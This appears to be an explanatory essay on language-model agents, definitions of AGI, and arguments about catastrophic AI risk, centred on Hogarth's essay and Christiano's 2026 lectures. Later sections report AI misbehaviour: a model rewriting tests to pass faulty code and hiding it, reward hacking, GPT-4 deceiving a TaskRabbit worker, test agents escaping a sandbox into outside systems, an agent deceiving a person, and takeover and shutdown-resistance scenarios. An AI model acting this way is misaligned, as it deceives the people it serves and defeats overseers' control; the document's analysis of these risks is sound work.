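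Human ratings are slow to collect, and people may prefer an answer that merely sounds right. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program to check answers instead. If a model tries to solve an equation ten times and succeeds three times, training makes it more likely to use the steps from those three attempts.

Developers have used such methods to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and invented reasons why this fitted. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The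 written steps help because they become part of the text from which the model predicts its answer. They also take more computing and are sometimes repetitive or irrelevant.

### Fixed weights and the context window

After release, a model's weights usually stay fixed until its developer issues an update. When you send a message, the model receives it as a string of tokens along with the earlier conversation. The model's context window is the longest string it can take in. GPT-3's held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, and later models have far longer windows.

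A model can use instructions, definitions and examples placed in its context window. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found that GPT-3 could use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after a single definition. On a test of general knowledge, it scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% after one example and 71.2% after several. Its weights didn't change during these tests. Researchers call this in-context learning, although Brown and colleagues left open whether the model was learning new tasks or recognising patterns from its training.

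If you spend an hour teaching a chatbot how your firm codes its invoices, it may end up doing this well, because your explanations are in the window and affect each prediction. But they exist only as text in that window, and a new conversation starts without them. The weights haven't changed, so the model will code your invoices no better than it did before the lesson. Even during a single long conversation, the software may drop or shorten your early messages to make room for new ones.

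Saved notes can carry a list of invoice codes into the next context window, but they work less well for a skill that is hard to write down, such as noticing when an invoice looks suspicious.

Developers can also use conversations to train a later version. Some of the prompts that OpenAI used for InstructGPT came from customers who had tried earlier versions. But this takes time, and one firm's invoice codes could easily get lost among everyone else's data. Changing the weights after every conversation would be quicker, but new training can damage old abilities, as it did with InstructGPT's skill at translation. The *International AI Safety Report* describes lasting memory and continual learning (gaining new knowledge or skills from experience after the main training has ended) as an important area of development.

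### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own can only produce text. To make it an agent, developers put it inside a program that can act on that text. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this surrounding software scaffolding. It typically works like this:

1. The program gives the model a goal and a description of its tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code.
2. The model writes a request to use one of the tools.
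3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the context window.
4. The model uses the result to choose its next action, and the cycle continues until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or cost.

An agent fixing a shop's website might search the code for the wrong price, edit a file and run a test. If the test fails, the error message is added to the model's context window and the model can try another edit. During a long job, the agent may also save a note, such as "the price is wrong only for members", in a file outside the model to read later. The European Commission says that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different things, though an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model.

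The scaffolding, or software around a model, can matter as much as the model itself. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares two results for OpenAI's Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles in which an agent must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without written instructions. The same model scored 62.7% with standard scaffolding and 99.9% with scaffolding that preserved its reasoning between requests. Preserving its reasoning lets an agent build on what it has already worked out within a task, without any change to its weights.

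Working in many steps also gives an agent more chances to make a harmful error. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Its chance of success can be much higher, because it may notice a mistake and fix it, as in the website example. But the *International AI Safety Report* describes a pop-up advertisement that derailed an entire task, which suggests that the agents of the time were often bad at recovering from mistakes.

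### Two different kinds of label

Introductory guides often present generative AI and AGI as contrasting kinds of machine. In the simplest version of this contrast, generative AI creates content while AGI thinks. Coursera's *Artificial General Intelligence vs. AI* describes ChatGPT as “generative AI, not artificial general intelligence”. edX's *What is artificial general intelligence?* distinguishes AGI by its ability to learn and adapt without being programmed for each task.

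This is misleading, because "generative AI" refers to a method and a kind of output, while "AGI" refers to a level and breadth of ability. It is like contrasting electric cars with fast ones. Coursera could still be right that ChatGPT isn't an AGI, but the reason would have to be something ChatGPT can't do. The distinction in edX's guide has a similar problem, since GPT-3 could already attempt new tasks from a typed instruction in 2020, though often badly.

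An AGI would also create content, and Burnell and colleagues include generation among their ten faculties. A mathematical proof is content too, and a reasoning model reaches one by generating its intermediate steps. Burnell and colleagues, like most people who define AGI by ability, look at what a system can accomplish rather than how it does so, which leaves open whether this process deserves to be called thinking.

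A generative system may fall short of AGI, be part of an AGI or be an AGI itself. A program that only composes music falls short. A language model might be one component of an AGI that had a separate memory and planning system. A generative model that could do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do would be an AGI, however it had learned to do them. An AGI might also use a method other than generative AI.

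EU law also treats generative models as broad. *Recital 99* of the AI Act calls large generative models a typical example of general-purpose AI, but the threshold for generality is low. Under another recital, quoted in European Commission guidance, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers) and was trained on a large amount of data in the usual way. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and few people would call it an AGI.

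The table separates differences that follow from the meaning of the words from those that depend on how well present systems work:

| | Present generative AI | AGI | Definition or fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training aim | Imitate data, then often earn rewards for good answers | Any aim that produces the ability | Definition |
| Learning after release | Weights usually fixed, with notes and later updates | Many definitions require new learning | Fixed weights are a fact about present systems; what AGI requires is a matter of definition |
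| Autonomy | None in a bare model, more in an agent | Some definitions require it | Autonomy of a product is a fact; the requirement is a matter of definition |
| Breadth | From one kind of output to a wide range of tasks | The full range of human intellectual tasks | AGI is broad by definition; the breadth of a model is a fact |
| Reliability | Uneven | Stricter definitions require dependable work | Unevenness is a fact about present systems; the standard is a matter of definition |

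How much fixed weights limit a system depends on the kind of learning a definition of AGI requires. Burnell and colleagues quote the early definition from Goertzel and Pennachin's book, under which a system must be able to learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created. In-context learning might meet that definition, but it would not by itself be enough to pass the tests used by Hendrycks and colleagues, which check whether a system still remembers something the next day.

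The definitions disagree more about autonomy. OpenAI's Charter requires it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further and suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", a combination of high autonomy, breadth and skill. *Levels of AGI*, by contrast, grades autonomy separately, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains. A highly capable model that only answered questions could therefore be an AGI under *Levels of AGI* but not under the Charter. Its developer might meet the Charter's definition by adding scaffolding, without further training.

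Breadth is also a matter of degree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised *Levels of AGI* for sorting systems into only "narrow" and "general", and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. On such a scale, a language model can rank above a chess program because it does far more, even though it still can't do everything an office worker can.

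Current systems are least reliable on tasks that differ from their training data. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States, but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. It also reports that irrelevant details can make models much worse at mathematics problems, and that models sometimes invent books or biographies. Next-token prediction helps explain these inventions, because it rewards likely text, and a false book title can look as likely as a real one. All this evidence dates from before December 2025, and newer models may do better.

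Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that such failures matter because AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence, including in unfamiliar situations. They say that people who claim AGI has arrived have redefined it as good performance on tests. The history supports them on flexibility, since Goertzel and Pennachin asked for the ability to learn to solve new problems, but it supports them less well on reliability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's formula as having robustness at its core, but the formula gives complicated environments so little weight that an agent could fail every time in one and lose almost nothing from its score.

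## Ian Hogarth's warning and the case that AGI could be catastrophic

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse others of lowering the standard for AGI, but Ian Hogarth set it much higher than most definitions do. In his essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, published in the *Financial Times* on 13 April 2023, he warned that a few companies were racing to build a machine that could make humanity obsolete or destroy it.

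Hogarth had himself invested in that race, backing more than 50 AI start-ups from 2014, including Anthropic and the defence company Helsing. He also wrote an annual report on the state of AI with another investor, Nathan Benaich. He had trained as an engineer at Cambridge, built a system in 2005 that learned to label images of breast-cancer biopsies, and later co-founded a music-technology company.

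Hogarth's concerns came to a head at a dinner in London in February 2023, when he asked one of the guests, a researcher who had made important contributions to the field, how far away AGI was. The researcher said it was possible “from now onwards”. Hogarth asked whether the researcher shouldn't warn people. The man seemed to him to be struggling with the question but carried along by the pace of progress. At home, Hogarth thought of his four-year-old and grew angry that a small group of private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. He considered himself part of the community responsible.

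### From human-level to God-like

Hogarth first defines AGI in a fairly ordinary way, as a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can. He writes that a three-letter acronym doesn't capture its enormity, so he calls it "God-like AI". He means a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it.

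These descriptions could fit very different machines. A system that could do any human task might do each one only about as well as a good professional, and no single professional can transform the world. Hogarth gives no argument for the step from such a system to one that could. He comes closest in his last paragraph, where he predicts that someone will eventually remove people from the process of improving AI and so create a system capable of infinite self-improvement. He acknowledges that people dispute the step, writing that much of the debate depends on whether AGI will be God-like or “merely ‘human level’”.

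Read charitably, "any task that humans can" might include everything that the best specialists do, and a machine with all their skills would already be more capable than any living person. Even so, a reader can accept that AGI is possible without accepting that God-like AI is.

### Hogarth's evidence

Hogarth's main evidence is the growth in computing. By his figures, the largest training run used about 10¹⁶ operations in 2012 and about 10²⁴ in 2022, a hundred-millionfold rise, or a doubling about every four and a half months. Over the same period, models went from recognising everyday pictures at a beginner's level to passing medical and legal exams. He adds that abilities jump sharply as developers add computing and data, so nobody can be sure what the next model will do.

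Work on alignment had not kept up. Hogarth and Benaich found that in 2021 the main laboratories employed fewer than 100 alignment researchers in total. They made up about 2% of the staff at DeepMind, 7% at OpenAI and 42% at Anthropic, though Hogarth thought that Anthropic was caught in the same race. He also considered most of the progress cosmetic, since developers had learnt to stop a model from giving some bad answers without understanding what went on inside it. He contrasted this with the first nuclear test in 1945, before which physicists had worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They understood the physics well enough to show that this was almost impossible, but nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a large language model.

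The comparison with 1945 is the best part of his case, because it doesn't depend on any forecast. The computing figures are weaker evidence. They show how hard the companies were trying, but not what they would achieve, and a further hundred-millionfold rise would run into limits on chips and electricity.

One of Hogarth's examples looks less striking now. He wrote that GPT-4 had told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep robots out. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran that test. In June 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell examined the published details and pointed out how much the researchers had helped, for example by carrying out the model's steps on the web for it. Hogarth did mention that they had prompted the model to find a worker. The model still came up with the lie itself,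 so the episode is decent evidence that it could deceive someone, but not that it could plan and carry out a deception alone.

His other example was that OpenAI's models had gone from the bottom 10% of bar-exam results to the top 10% in one generation. In 2024 Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, showed that the top-10% figure came from comparing GPT-4 with a group that included many people who had already failed. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates, and at about the 48th percentile of those who passed. Percentiles also exaggerate the jump. OpenAI reported that the score rose from 213 to 298 out of 400, a big improvement, but the percentile rose so much because most candidates score between those two numbers.

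### Two paths to disaster and an island

Hogarth saw two paths to disaster. One, which harms particular groups, had already begun. He mentioned a Belgian man who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and the use of copied voices and faces for fraud. The other path could rapidly affect all life on Earth. He thought society should deal with both at once and that it had enough money to do so.

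He suggested that governments regulate useful narrow AI through trials, as they do new medicines, and treat attempts at God-like AI like experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In his thought experiment, "the Island", experts would do all the work on God-like AI at a highly secure site cut off from outside networks. Such work would be illegal anywhere else, and nothing could leave for sale until its makers had proved it safe. His model for taking the profit out of research was CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together.

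The Island's demand for proof would amount to an indefinite ban on selling large models, because by Hogarth's own account nobody understands them well enough to prove them safe. CERN is also an easier case, since no company could make a fortune from a private particle collider. Every government that joined the Island would know what it was giving up, and would have to trust whoever ran it with the most powerful technology in the world.

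For the near future, Hogarth urged governments to control access to the most advanced chips and to question laboratory heads under oath about their timelines and safety problems. He said he would stop investing in companies that added to the race, but he expected it to continue, probably until a catastrophe alerted people to the danger.

He had also signed the open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,800 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a six-month pause on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. The companies did not pause. Some of the signatures turned out to be fake, and some researchers whose work the letter cited disagreed with it. The three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks were divided. Yoshua Bengio signed, Yann LeCun mocked the letter, and Hogarth placed Geoffrey Hinton somewhere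 in the middle. Other critics called the danger hype.

Two months after the essay, the British government made Hogarth chair of a new taskforce on advanced AI, with £100 million to spend. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute is nothing like the Island and has no power to stop a release, but it tests models with the cooperation of the companies that make them, which provides some of the outside scrutiny Hogarth had asked for.

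### The argument in four premises

Hogarth's essay mixes reporting and personal feeling with a more general argument, which other people have made more carefully. It has four premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. The machine may pursue aims that its makers did not intend.
3. It could resist correction, and people might be unable to stop it.
4. Competition pushes developers to build it before they have solved these problems.

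If all four premises are true, people could permanently lose control of their future, and many or all of them could die. The premises can be worrying without being certain. If each has a 50% chance of being true, assuming the ones above it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. At 80% each, it is 41%, and at 20% each, it is under 0.2%. These figures are invented, but they help explain how informed people can differ only moderately on each premise but enormously on the conclusion.

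### Building something smarter than people

Some researchers think present methods will not lead to AGI at all. Even if they do, progress might stop at roughly human level, a possibility that Hogarth's essay does not address.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that once AI systems can do all the research needed to improve AI, each improvement provides more and better automated researchers for the next one. He thinks the field could then make more progress on algorithms in six months than in the near-decade since the invention of the transformer, and that the result would be superintelligence. He calls the existing evidence for such a feedback loop very uncertain.

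Part of his case doesn't depend on the loop, because software is easy to copy. A firm that needs ten thousand good engineers has to find and pay them, but a developer with one AI engineer could run ten thousand copies if it had enough chips. Christiano said in November that, if progress continued as it had since 2018, the world could have billions of systems in four years that outperformed the best people at everything and thought much faster, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). That is a very long extrapolation, but enormous numbers of human-level machines would challenge human control much more than Hogarth's definition of AGI alone suggests.

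### How a machine could have the wrong aims

Hogarth borrows an example from a 2021 lecture by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In it, the United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic. The UN knows that badly specified objectives are dangerous, so it insists that the by-products be non-toxic and harmless to fish. The AGI invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every requirement, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly dies.

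The UN's mistake was to leave oxygen off the list. Any instruction mentions only some of the things people care about, and a powerful machine may sacrifice the others if that helps it carry out the instruction. Adding oxygen would prevent this disaster, but not one involving something else that nobody thought to mention.

A present-day chatbot knows that people need to breathe and that the UN would not want them to suffocate, so it is a good objection to Russell's example that no intelligent system would be so literal. The objection doesn't refute the premise, though, because knowing what people want is different from being motivated to do it. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, said in Toronto in November 2026 that “being intelligent and wanting what we want” are very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

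Small examples of the difference already exist. Nate Soares, a researcher who warns of extinction from AI, described one to Mounk, a podcast host. Users had asked a model to fix a program, and it altered the tests so that the faulty program would pass. When they complained, it admitted the mistake, then altered the tests again and hid the change. The model seems to have known what they wanted. These are anecdotes from users, but they are hard to explain as misunderstandings.

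Christiano has a more general explanation. Developers use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as possible, but the reward is only a score, and an agent may find ways to raise it without doing the job. If a grading program detects nine out of ten kinds of cheating, training will discourage those nine and reward the tenth. In the published text of his lectures, Christiano and Wiblin report that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

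There is strong evidence that AI models behave in unintended ways, such as cheating on programming tasks, but much less evidence that more capable models will combine such behaviour into a lasting aim of their own, such as running the world. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, asks whether researchers go back and forth “a bit too easily” between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. Russell imagines a machine that pursues a single aim without limit, whereas real models pick up a jumble of habits in training, and a tendency to fake test results might remain just one of them.

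Some people accept the danger but think engineers can design AI to avoid it. In *Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Craig Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, told Shapira that a network of AIs could check one another's work faster than people can think. This would help if the systems had different faults, but copies of one model would probably have the same ones, and might cooperate instead of reporting problems.

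### Switching it off

Unlike a crashed plane or a chemical spill, a machine with the wrong aims might hide from investigators and try to stop people from repairing the damage. It might do so without fearing death or enjoying power, because it could achieve very little once someone had switched it off. For example, an agent trained only to get a high score would have a reason to prevent any interruption that lowered the score.

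The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes between whether AIs will ever be able to disempower humanity and whether they would choose to. This distinction is helpful because each calls for different measures. Secure data centres and limits on what an agent can reach make a takeover harder, while better training makes a system less likely to try.

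Hinton doubts that people could stay in charge of machines much smarter than themselves. He compares it to a five-year-old supervising an adult and says that nature has few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The analogy is weaker than it looks because laws and institutions give people power that intelligence alone does not overcome. Ordinary managers can therefore supervise brilliant scientists, and voters can remove politicians far cleverer than they are. A superintelligence in a data center would also depend on people for electricity and repairs.

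Christiano answers that such a system could gain power over those institutions. He thinks AI could have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons. He also thinks shutting it down would be harder than it sounds, partly because companies and governments would already depend on it, and any that stopped using it would fall behind the rest. The objection is therefore strongest now, while people still do most of the important work, and gets weaker as they hand more of it to machines.

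People could also lose control of a superintelligence that obeyed them perfectly, because they might be approving decisions they had no way to judge. Conitzer compares an AI that sincerely wants to know what people think of its decisions to a person asking their dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog has views about dinner and the park, but it can't understand the question, and even after the move it won't know what the alternatives were.

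### The pressure to hurry

Hogarth thought the leaders of the laboratories were racing despite the danger because they believed that success would be hugely good for humanity, that the result would be better if they were in control, and that history would remember them. He knew many of them personally and believed they would welcome government intervention. In private, many admitted that they had not found a way to slow down together.

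Hinton makes a similar point about Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because of concerns about safety. He says in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* that the company has to raise money to compete, which makes it hard to put people's interests first, and that the law requires companies to maximise profits for shareholders. This overstates Anthropic's legal duty to shareholders, since it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors can balance profit against a public purpose. But investors can still put pressure on it, and Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

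The best objection is that developers also have selfish reasons to be careful. An AI that attacks other companies would be bad for its makers' business, and they would be among the victims of a catastrophe. The most powerful laboratories are also few enough to come to an agreement. Christiano, who thinks the race is dangerous, says that leading developers could do a lot to improve matters on their own, including by slowing down.

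These incentives work much better against ordinary accidents than against a takeover. A company that releases a faulty product pays for the damage and does better next time. If the damage were permanent, the company would have no chance to learn from it, and each company could tell itself that a rival would have taken the same risk anyway. OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious rival would ease this competitive pressure, if OpenAI still means to keep it.

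### Christiano's lectures

By November 2026 the most prominent person making this case was Christiano. He helped invent the training on human feedback that made InstructGPT possible, and later led safety work at the US government's AI institute. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. According to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026), his three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November covered alignment, control of self-improving AI, and government. He gave them in a personal capacity, not on behalf of OpenAI.

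Christiano began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even the American president, would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US army. He thought many people would probably die during the takeover or soon after.

He has given several estimates, which are easy to confuse because they refer to different events and conditions:

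| Date in 2026 | Event | Condition | His estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | All things considered | 4% |
| September | The same within three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November | AI takeover, with no date given | Developers take the fastest and easiest route | Something like a coin flip |
| November | AI takeover within one year | None stated | More like 10% than 1% |
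| November | AI takeover within one year | Full speed, without precautions that would significantly slow developers down | Significantly more than 10% |
| November | Superintelligence within one year | No slowdown | About one in three |

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attached the coin flip to “the next year or so”, although Christiano gave no date for it. Christiano's view of the coming year may also have changed less than the headlines suggest. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk was more like 10% than 1%, and his earlier estimate of 4% is also closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%. His longer-term view has changed more clearly. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave only a 15% chance that the powerful AI they were discussing would arrive by 2030.

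His most quoted remark was that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so the claim implies a lifetime risk of more than 25% for a typical listener. This is compatible with his 15% estimate for three years only if much of the danger comes later, which he says it does.

None of these numbers comes from a model. Christiano said that any figure expresses someone's subjective opinion, because there are no similar cases from which to calculate one. Jensen Huang, the former head of the chip company Nvidia, called Hinton's 10% estimate “not grounded on science”, according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026). He is right that it isn't a scientific measurement, but neither is any estimate of 0.1%. Huang also ran a company that profited enormously from the race.

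The lectures also included evidence about the pace of progress. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano as saying that AI now does acceptable work on about 40% of the freelance jobs in one test, up from under 2% a year ago. The jobs take a person about ten hours each. He also claimed that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. He took this as a warning that the same could happen in AI research, though he conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power. This evidence supports the first premise of the argument but has little bearing on whether the resulting systems would turn against anyone.

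Others in or close to the laboratories have given similar warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, said in September that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was more than 10%, and Hinton called 10% a reasonable estimate, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Christiano cited a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as an example of the concern that rapidly self-improving AI is incompatible with safe development. Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit how smart superintelligence becomes is based on a similar fear.

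Gary Marcus, a critic of the claim that AGI has arrived, disagrees. He thinks AI could worsen the threats from cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity in the near term. He and Christiano are partly discussing different outcomes, since the AI takeover Christiano describes could leave many people alive.

Wilkins thinks that Christiano undermines his warning by sitting on OpenAI's board, and asks why someone who believed it wouldn't be tearing the wires out of the walls. Christiano says he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. People can reasonably doubt whether one board member will make much difference, but his board seat tells us little about whether his argument is sound. A company director also has more to lose than to gain by telling the public that his industry may kill them.

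### Agents that went beyond their limits

Christiano relied heavily on two incidents from 2026. In July, agents whose cybersecurity skills OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and entered systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the actions against Hugging Face, according to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*. OpenAI said it had since changed how it tests and protects agents. In the other incident, during an evaluation by the institute Hogarth had helped set up, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude tried to make a harmful change to other people's software and deceived a person who stood in its way.

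One objection is that neither group of agents was trying to take over anything. The OpenAI agents were working toward a good result on a hacking test. If you ask a system to break into computers and fail to contain it properly, it may well break into the wrong ones. On this view, both incidents show careless testing, and the remedy is to contain the tests better.

Christiano accepts much of this. He and Wiblin say that the July incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. In the incident with Claude, the agent did treat a person as an obstacle, on a very small scale, but it had no ambition to take full control either.

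He would reply that a takeover needn't begin with an AI seeking power. An agent pursuing a high score that has learnt to get around whatever blocks it might eventually treat human control as one more obstacle. This is plausible, but predicts the behaviour of much more capable systems. The incidents are good evidence that agents will exceed their limits to complete a task, and that large numbers of them can cooperate to do so. They also weaken Kaplan's hope that AIs would keep one another in check. But they are poor evidence that agents would keep fighting for control once the task was over, or that they would win.

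It is unclear what better evidence would look like before it was too late. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* predicts that there will be some warning signs but that they will be confusing and ambiguous, partly because a clever enough system would hide any intent to harm. That possibility is a reason not to take good behaviour in tests as proof of safety, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, since a harmless system and a very deceptive one could produce the same results. To tell them apart, researchers would need to examine a model's aims directly, and Christiano says that current methods of supervising advanced systems are unproven.

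### Calls to slow down

The calls of 2026 have a different target from the 2023 letter, which set a limit based on how powerful a system was. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better protection against theft. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports him as saying that unsophisticated intruders recently got far enough into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of their work on algorithms. If the laboratories later needed to slow down for safety, a rival with stolen methods could carry on. He thinks fixing security would take at least several months and possibly as long as a year.

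This partly answers the usual objection that a pause would let China or a less careful company catch up. If rivals can steal each advance, racing ahead doesn't produce a secure lead. The argument is weaker for rivals that make their own discoveries. A pause on algorithms would also be hard to verify, because inspectors can count chips in a data centre but can't tell whether researchers have found a better algorithm. Christiano's final lecture called for more openness from developers, shared safety standards and international coordination, all of which would take longer to arrange than a pause at two companies.

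Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible development. By November, people were protesting at Anthropic and suing to stop the AI companies. Christiano admits that few people share his view that work on algorithms should stop now. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he hasn't said where his colleagues on the board stand.

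## The case that AGI is close and worth having

The people building AGI accept part of this warning. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They carried on because they expect enormous benefits and think someone else will build AGI if they don't.

### What the builders hope for

Hassabis talks about "root-node" problems, whose solutions open up whole branches of research. His example is protein structure. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding one in the laboratory could take years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence. The company has published about 200 million predictions, and the work won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He expects AGI to solve many problems of this kind, in energy as well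 as medicine, and calls the result "radical abundance". In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help end all disease, perhaps within a decade or so.

AlphaFold is excellent evidence that AI can speed up science, but it is a narrow system, so it doesn't show that speeding up science requires AGI. Predicting a protein's shape is also only an early step in developing a drug. Later stages, especially trials in people, take most of the time and money.

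Amodei addresses this difficulty in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He accepts that cells grow at their own speed, that trials take time and that laws and habits slow progress. But he imagines AI doing the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who run them. He also thinks that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology, and that AI could make such discoveries about ten times as often. He therefore expects 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, with cures for most cancers and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. This forecast depends on the factor of ten, which is an informed guess.

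Altman puts more weight on price. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s. If expert advice cost almost nothing, people who can't afford a lawyer or live far from a doctor would gain the most. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that about 300 million people a week already ask ChatGPT health questions, and that OpenAI might also help find patients for drug trials. The 300 million figure shows demand for health advice but doesn't measure whether the advice makes people healthier.

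If AGI could prevent most disease, people would die waiting for it who could have been saved. This is probably the best reason to hurry, since about 60 million people die each year. But how fast to go also depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk from AGI. If waiting a year lowered the chance of AGI killing all eight billion people by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average. Someone who thinks a delay would achieve much less than that, and who cares mainly about people alive today, should want AGI sooner.

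### Why a careful developer might want to be first

In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk to say that humanity was almost certainly not going to stop developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI seven months later. Anthropic's founders reason similarly. If powerful AI is coming regardless, they would rather the leading developers be ones who care about safety.

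Brockman makes a more modest case. He told Stratechery that before 2015 he had concluded that the best thing he could do with his career was to help AI go even slightly better than it would without him.

He also gave an example of how a lead can help, which OpenAI calls the "Defender's Window". The first company to build a model that is very good at breaking into computers can lend it to defenders before attackers have anything similar, so that the defenders can find and repair holes in their own systems. If a careless company or a criminal group built such a model first, the repairs would come after the attacks.

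But every developer can make the same argument, and each one that acts on it gives the others a reason to hurry. In an invented example, a careless company would otherwise reach AGI alone, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A careful company enters and has an even chance of winning. Both now rush, so the risk is 10% if the careful company wins and 30% if the careless one does. The average is still 20%, and AGI has probably come sooner. If the careless company's risk rose only to 22%, the average would fall to 16%, and entering the race would have reduced the risk. The argument therefore depends on how much less careful an extra competitor makes the others.

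The history is discouraging, since OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, Anthropic began as an alternative to OpenAI, and Google rushed out its own chatbot after ChatGPT succeeded. The claim that someone will build AGI anyway is also least convincing when it comes from the few companies that can afford to try.

The argument also depends on the developer actually being careful, and OpenAI, which talks of a window for defenders, made poor use of that window at first. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that OpenAI had neglected its own security before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Brockman replied that OpenAI had kept the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to seal them off, and that they had found creative ways out. OpenAI has since moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work and used Astra to look for weaknesses in its own systems.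 Brockman conceded that OpenAI could perhaps have started this work a couple of months earlier, though with weaker models.

On the other hand, a leading company can slow down in a way that outsiders can't. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. This is better evidence of care than a mission statement, since it presumably cost the company money. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow its releases without pausing them. According to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Legg called the idea “worth considering”.

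### The argument that generality came with language

Some researchers think that AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argued this in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the chatbots of the time with ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and awkward by later standards, but it was already a general-purpose computer, and later machines only did the same thing better.

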